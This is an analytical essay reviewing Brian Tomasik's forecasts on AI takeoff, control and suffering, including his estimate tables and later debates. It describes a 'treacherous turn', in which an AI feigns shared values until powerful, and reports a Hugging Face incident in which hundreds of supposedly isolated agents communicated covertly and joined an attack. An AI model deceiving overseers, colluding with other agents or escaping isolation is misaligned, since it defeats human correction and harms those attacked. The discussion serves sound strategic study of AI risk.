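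Tomasik also expected alarm to come before AGI, and it came sooner than he thought. In his plan for the field, AI safety becomes a mainstream political topic after perhaps 25 to 50 years. Grace and colleagues describe governments around the world starting to address AI regulation in 2023, nine years after the first version of the essay. Tomasik also gave a 67% probability that, at least ten years before AGI, the debate about AGI risk would be as mainstream as global warming was in 2015. That forecast will fail if AGI arrives in 2030, because the debate was nowhere near that mainstream in 2020.

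In a November 2015 note, Tomasik predicted that tools would come before agents and that near-term AI safety would mostly concern things like computer security and drones. He was right that tools would come first, but wrong about how long the gap would be. The Hugging Face break-in supports his prediction about security, although autonomous agents carried it out.

### Has the takeoff been soft?

Progress up to 2026 looks gradual, in that each model is a moderate step beyond the last. This is only limited support for Tomasik, because "takeoff" refers to what happens after AI reaches human level. Yampolskiy expected gradual progress up to human level and a hard takeoff afterwards, and events so far fit his view just as well.

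Progress has been gradual but also fast. Tomasik mostly pictured small steps spread over decades, but tenfold growth a year also consists of small steps. He thought it pretty improbable that human-level AI would take over within months, days or hours, and suggested that a few years might be the best scenario to focus on. That is still a reasonable guess, though the shorter end of that range now looks more likely than it did in 2014.

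The feedback for a hard takeoff would have to come from AI systems doing AI research. Much of that work is programming, where models are improving quickly as measured by the time horizons. But it also takes judgment about which ideas are worth trying, and Fable 5 still did worse than people at this in the test by Baig and colleagues. A fast feedback loop looks more plausible than it did in 2014, but whether one will develop is still untested.

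### Many powers first, one in the end

Tomasik thought that one country might lead in AI, but that many groups developing it in parallel was perhaps more likely. Even a country with a monopoly might not take over the world, just as the United States didn't bomb the Soviet Union during the several years after 1945 when it was the only nuclear power. But AI would allow much better surveillance than was possible in the 1940s, so a country might keep its monopoly without drastic measures, or it might outcompete everyone economically. He also liked Hanson's comparison with someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron, and who might picture a blacksmith forging an industry alone and waving it about in the town square.

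Tomasik gave a soft takeoff a 70% probability, but he also gave 72% to a singleton in the long run, because whoever gathered central power would be unlikely to lose it again. These forecasts are compatible because they are about different times. Since the two probabilities add up to 142%, there must be at least a 42% probability of both happening. He gave only 25% to a full world government before human-level AGI, so most of the 72% is about what happens later.

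So far, the evidence favors several competing powers, at least in software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, and Chinese companies release strong ones that anyone can download. Hardware is far more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the United States has restricted exports of the best ones to China since 2022.

A small lag might also grow. If a rival were three months behind and AI made research ten times faster at the leading company alone, those three months would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate. Tomasik expected that rivals could keep up during a takeoff, but this is still untested, and events since 2014 provide little evidence about whether a singleton would follow.

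### Losing control slowly

Tomasik did not consider a soft takeoff safe. He compared it to the world economy, which is more capable than any person, uses its output to make better tools for producing more, and moves in directions that no individual chose. AI systems could gain wealth and then political power in the same way. History has many slow replacements of this kind, such as one ethnic group displacing another. He also mentioned a milder case, the United States after the Second World War, which gained enormous influence without killing everyone else.

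Scott Alexander objected to treating corporations as superintelligent because no number of ordinary eight-year-olds, however well organized, could beat a chess grandmaster. Tomasik replied that organizations do improve over time, because the successful ones last longer and others copy them, and that software is much easier to fit into a larger system than people are. Alexander is probably right that a corporation is a poor model of a very intelligent machine, but Tomasik's argument requires only that a system can escape everyone's control without a sudden jump in intelligence.

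Tomasik's essay cited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, for the view that "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments" were unlikely to make AI superhuman. In an estimate published in 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 22%. The two views are compatible, since continuous progress can still end in a takeover.

### Teaching values early

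Tomasik's main suggestion for keeping control was to "socialize" AI systems by training values into them, much as parents and society do with children. The systems would read about human history and ethics, learn from large collections of moral judgments, and get rewards or punishments for what they did. He thought a combination of methods would probably work best. He also wanted the systems to hold these values even when nobody was controlling them.

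This is a good description of how companies now train language models. A model first learns to predict a huge amount of human writing, then from examples of good answers, and then from rewards, some of which reflect human ratings. In his military scenario, set in 2070, the designers put their AIs in "read-only" mode before letting them read foreign propaganda, so that it can't change their motives. Most language models are permanently in a similar mode once they are on sale, because using them doesn't alter what they learned in training.

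The biggest difference is in when values are introduced. Tomasik wanted developers to build them in from the start, while systems were still simple, and to improve them as intelligence grew. Today most of the training in values comes after a model has learned most of what it knows. His hope that developers could learn from non-fatal mistakes has held up so far, since they have been able to correct each generation of models in the next, but this depends on takeoff staying slow enough.

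It also depends on being able to see the mistakes. A capable AI might pretend to share our values until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Tomasik thought this might be the biggest single problem for machine ethics, even in a slow takeoff, because a small update or enough time to think could set it off. Good behavior in tests is therefore weak evidence about a very capable system, although he thought such tests could work for AI below human level.

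To deal with this, he suggested what he called a half-baked idea, that developers could build several AI systems with different designs and similar abilities and let the honest ones expose the others. He had low hopes for it, because it would be expensive and one system would probably pull ahead. The Hugging Face incident also gives reason for doubt. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. But the agents all came from one company, so they weren't the independent designs he had in mind.

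## Estimates of suffering and the choice of projects

People who look for ways to keep control of AI assume that losing control would be worse. A suffering reducer can't take that for granted, since AI that carries out human wishes might cause more suffering than AI that ignores them. In the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk site, Tomasik tried to compare the two outcomes by listing possible sources of suffering and guessing how large each would be.

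### The made-up estimates

Tomasik called the figures "made-up", and their units are arbitrary. A figure is negative if the outcome causes suffering and positive if it prevents suffering. He used "human-inspired AI" to mean AI that pursues human values.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines in robot workers, virtual scientists and other processes | −20 | −30 |
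| Painful experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Behavior that humans would regard as crazy or extreme | −10 | – |
| Unforeseen ways to make more universe, and so more minds | −100 | −70 |
| Wild-animal suffering that environmentalists preserve | – | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | – | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
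| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Tomasik thought that an AI might not be able to understand brains or ecosystems from simple models, and might have to simulate them many times in fine detail, without any digital equivalent of an anaesthetic. He expected people to run such simulations somewhat more humanely. But he estimated slightly more suffering in subroutines under human control, because human values are varied and need constant computation, whereas a paperclip needs none once an AI has made it.

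The biggest difference is in the simulations people would run for their own sake. Tomasik's examples include violent video games with conscious monsters, and insects that spiders eat on the ceiling while a party goes on below. He didn't think most such simulations would contain intense suffering, but there might be a huge number of them.

Tomasik gave no totals, but his figures add up to a slight advantage of 18.2 points for uncontrolled AI. Changing the simulations figure for human-inspired AI from −100 to −80 would reverse the result. Most of the support for human control comes from the two items about unforeseen discoveries. Without them, the totals would be −110 for uncontrolled AI and −208.2 for human-inspired AI, which would look nearly twice as bad.

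The type of goal matters even more. Most of the first column assumes a maximizer, whose goal is best served by the largest possible universe. A smaller universe would better serve a minimizer, such as an AI whose goal is to eliminate cancer. For a minimizer, Tomasik suggested changing the −100 to +50 because he guessed that expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it. This improves the total for uncontrolled AI from −210 to −60. He guessed that minimizers were less common than maximizers but didn't know by how much. If one uncontrolled AI in five were a minimizer, the average total would be −180.

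Later in the essay, Tomasik writes that a "first-guess calculation" might slightly favor human-inspired AI. His own figures point the other way, and more strongly after allowing for minimizers, so the list doesn't support his slight preference for human control. He doesn't explain the mismatch. He may have revised one passage and not the other, or he may never have added up the columns.

The first column also depends on what counts as suffering. Stafforini thought uncontrolled AI would probably cause no suffering, because he rejected Tomasik's view that something suffers roughly to the degree that we decide to care about it. He expected human-controlled AI to produce some suffering, though much more happiness, so he gave only a 5% chance that human control would mean less suffering. If he is right, the first total should be close to zero, and this disagreement matters far more than the small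 adjustments.

Tomasik saw reasons an AI's projects might involve little suffering. Once a paperclip maximizer had built its factories, simple machines could run them in a fixed routine, with few accidents and no hunger or predators. He still thought it plausible that robots that had to navigate and avoid danger much as animals do would feel something like stress or fear.

### Near misses

Tomasik's table leaves out a risk he described separately, in which designers get an AI's values almost right. Suppose they want it to create many happy simulated people. To save computing power, the AI skimps on detail, and the people it creates suffer from mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that don't suit them. If nobody can shut the AI down, this could go on at an enormous scale.

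A paperclip maximizer would rarely do this by accident, because paperclips are nothing like people. An AI under firm human control is also less likely to, since people would notice the problem and fix it. Tomasik therefore thought the risk might be highest if safety research advanced far enough to give AI roughly human goals but not far enough to keep humans in charge.

If so, progress in safety could make things worse before it made them better, and the value of a little more research would depend on how much the field had already achieved. Lukas Gloor raised a similar worry about "half-right" values in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. An AI might want sentient beings to exist but misjudge how happy they are, or not care. This worry seems more relevant to language models than the paperclip story does, since companies train them on human writing and judgments. But the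 scenario requires that companies lose the ability to correct their models, which they still have.

### From 65% to 52%

In the 2015 version of his table of beliefs, which Stafforini copied, Tomasik gave a 65% chance that, after thinking about the problem for another ten years, he would believe human control would mean less suffering. In the later version, on Reducing Suffering, he gave a 52% chance that human control would mean less suffering in expectation. Because the questions differ, the 13-point drop doesn't reliably measure how much he changed his mind.

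He also seems to have become more doubtful about long-run predictions. Between the two versions, he went from 60% to 50% confident that the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, reduces future suffering. His confidence that climate change causes more suffering than it prevents fell by the same amount, also from 60%. In a footnote, he explained that the long-run effects of anyone's actions are extremely hard to predict. He added that he might go no higher than 60–65% even if effective altruism were entirely focused on suffering, so his 52% is close to undecided.

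Tomasik proposed that suffering reducers spend five to ten years deciding whether they should want controlled AI at all before lobbying for more safety research. Those years have passed, and the question is still unresolved.

### What a soft takeoff implied for strategy

As Tomasik had argued, a soft takeoff makes institutions and public values matter more. It also makes any single laboratory matter less. He saw DeepMind and similar companies as small parts of a long course of progress, and thought it was probably naive to try to shape the AI that would take over the world by influencing one of them. He saw some value in influencing these companies, but not vastly more than in influencing other powerful people.

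This advice depended on his long timelines as well as on a soft takeoff. Those timelines now look too long, and a few companies now build the leading systems, so the people who work at those companies probably matter more than he thought, even if the takeoff stays soft.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued for concentrating on hard takeoffs even if soft ones are more likely. A hard takeoff would come with the least warning, when the fewest people were working on the problem, so each additional person could make more of a difference.

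Tomasik called this reasonable but replied that hard takeoffs might be too improbable to deserve the highest priority. That reply is weak given his own probabilities. He gave a soft takeoff 70%, and if the other 30% is all hard takeoff, work on a hard takeoff needs to be only about 2.3 times as useful as work on a soft one to deserve priority. The reply is stronger if "hard" means taking months or less, which he thought pretty improbable. At a probability of 5%, for example, the work would have to be 19 times as useful.

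Tomasik's better reply was that studying the most likely futures also helps people choose between AI and other causes, while a plan for an unlikely future is useful mainly if that future arrives. He also thought that improving predictions of what will happen usually matters more than refining estimates of how good or bad each outcome would be. He wrote that medieval philosophers would have achieved little by working out which acts of devotion had the greatest upside, and more by asking whether God existed.

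Bostrom raised the related problem that better solutions would make most early preparation for a slow takeoff obsolete. Tomasik answered that some early work lasts, because mathematical limits on algorithms stay true and the first ideas to spread can shape a debate for decades, as images from the *Terminator* films did. Vinding later added that anyone hoping to influence the one system that will gain power must identify it in advance and could easily pick the wrong one. Institutions and social values might offer just as much influence over many systems at once.

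### The project scores

Tomasik scored eight kinds of AI work out of ten for their value to suffering reducers, again as rough guesses.

| Project | Score | His main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI causes more suffering | 10 | None |
| Safety work focused on suffering | 10 | People with other values may object |
| AI control and giving AI the right values | 4 | It might increase suffering |
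| Research on the politics and economics of takeoff | 3 | Others already study such trends |
| Promoting cooperation on AI values | 2 | Very hard to achieve |
| A safer start for brain emulation | 2 | Other AI will probably come first |
| Influencing the values of those likely to control AI | 2 | Less cooperative |
| Promoting a singleton | 1 | It might worsen an arms race |

Tomasik scored technical work on control higher than politics, cooperation or values, even though he expected a soft takeoff, and a gradual transition should favor those three. The two scores of ten come mostly from neglect, because almost nobody else was doing this work. He also expected control to attract massive investment in the coming decades.

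The low score for brain emulation (copying a person's brain into software) is a little surprising, because Tomasik was more confident that suffering reducers should want emulations to be safe than that they should want other AI to be safe. Emulated people would have human drives and would usually want to colonize space, so an unsafe emulation was unlikely to be a harmless minimizer. But in the later table he gave emulation only a 30% chance of coming first.

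Cooperation scored low because Tomasik saw only a 0.5% chance that anyone would build something very close to its ideal form, coherent extrapolated volition. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

### Failing safely

Suffering-focused safety asks how to make an AI less harmful if people lose control of it anyway. One way is to design it so that it won't colonize space. But Tomasik noted that people who could reliably enforce such a limit could probably control the AI altogether. He also suggested building minimizers instead of maximizers, and giving AI simple goals that might need fewer suffering subroutines.

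An AI whose goal is to have one paperclip on every planet can reach it with few resources, leaving more for checking its work, perhaps by running vast numbers of minds. A paperclip maximizer would use more of its resources to make paperclips, but it might also try to create new universes. Tomasik thought it might be safer to tell an AI to stop expanding once it was 70% sure that it had made a single paperclip.

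His made-up numbers give this approach some support. Turning an uncontrolled maximizer into a minimizer lowers his estimate of suffering by 150 points, about eight times the gap between uncontrolled and human-inspired AI. That support is shaky because all 150 points come from his guess about making or shrinking universes, but it shows why someone unsure about control might still care how control fails.

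Tomasik favored a mixed strategy for now. Most suffering reducers would work on questions specific to suffering, donate to AI safety when good opportunities came up, and leave the technical work to people especially suited to it. He thought that brilliant altruists working on AI safety already outnumbered those trying to reduce suffering in the far future several times over. He also liked that people with many different values could support safety work. Because the odds that controlling AI would reduce rather than increase suffering are so close to even, this cooperative benefit is a better reason to donate than any direct effect on suffering.

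### What he thought of MIRI's research

One possible recipient was MIRI, which was publishing mostly formal mathematics when Tomasik assessed it. He saw three motives for this. MIRI's staff believed that an AI nobody had proved safe would definitely not be safe, they didn't want to speed up the development of dangerous systems by building them, and they wanted to understand the theoretical limits of intelligence. He found the last motive the most compelling. Abstract theory has been useful before. Auction theory, for example, has earned governments billions of dollars. MIRI was also starting early on subjects that others neglected, such as decision theory.

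Tomasik doubted that people could ever completely prove a real AGI safe, because it would be too big and complicated. He agreed with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that any system with realistic computing power would probably be somewhat unpredictable, as brains are. In November 2015 he added that MIRI's picture of AI as a unified agent might be inaccurate even once AGI arrived. He would have put more money into "hacky, approximate solutions", and correctly expected such work to grow as more people took an interest in safety.

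Yudkowsky objected that nobody can show a vague proposal to be wrong, whereas people can show on a whiteboard that a simple mathematical idea fails. Near misses, in which an AI gets human values almost right, are another reason for caution about approximate methods. A rough method of keeping an AI correctable may be good enough, but Tomasik feared an AI that had only a rough copy of human values and that nobody could correct. In the later table, Tomasik gave a 53% chance that MIRI reduces suffering in the far future.

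### Later responses

Gloor made a stronger case than Tomasik for concentrating on AI. In an essay first written in November 2016, he called AI "the ultimate lever", because a superintelligent system would protect its own goals and might stay in control for millions of years, while the effects of most other good work fade as societies change. His argument doesn't require a hard takeoff, and he considered both fast and slow takeoffs plausible. He also expected a few rare scenarios to contain most of the future's expected suffering, just as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. If he is right, estimates for a typical uncontrolled AI, like those in Tomasik's first column, could leave out most of the expected suffering.

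One of Gloor's proposals was to increase people's concern for animals and for unfamiliar kinds of minds, especially among those likely to decide an AI's goals. Tomasik had given that kind of work only two points. Gloor conceded that the work might achieve nothing if researchers never learned how to give an AI the values they intended.

Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, replied that people who reached Gloor's conclusion hadn't thought carefully enough about what else they could do with their time. He also objected that discussions of superintelligence confuse cognitive abilities with the ability to achieve goals in general. Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and by that definition the most intelligent agents will tend to shape the future. But a machine that is excellent at reasoning might still lack the tools,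 resources and cooperation needed to achieve goals.

Other writers have broadened the subject from AI to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that these risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that people with many values have reason to prevent them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes. Most of Tomasik's table is about side effects, and only the 15 points for sadists are clearly about deliberate harm.

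*The moral blind spot in AI governance* applies the concern to policy. It warns that AI faithfully following society's present values could lock in society's moral failings. This is another reason to doubt that control is enough, and it makes work on values look more important than Tomasik's two points suggest.

Vinding used Tomasik's 52% in the debate over whether to pause AI development. Many supporters of a pause treat human control as good and its loss as bad, and Vinding called this inaccurate "even to a first approximation", because humans in control might also cause terrible suffering. He didn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but he doubted that any realistic pause would clearly help and thought work on the worst outcomes was more promising.

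A pause could be useful for reasons other than keeping humans in charge, so the 52% doesn't settle the matter. Tomasik thought slower progress was probably better because it would give society more time to sort through the issues. But he advised against lobbying for restrictions in the short term, because he saw AI developers as the allies safety advocates needed most and thought no project was likely to produce anything dangerous within a decade or two.
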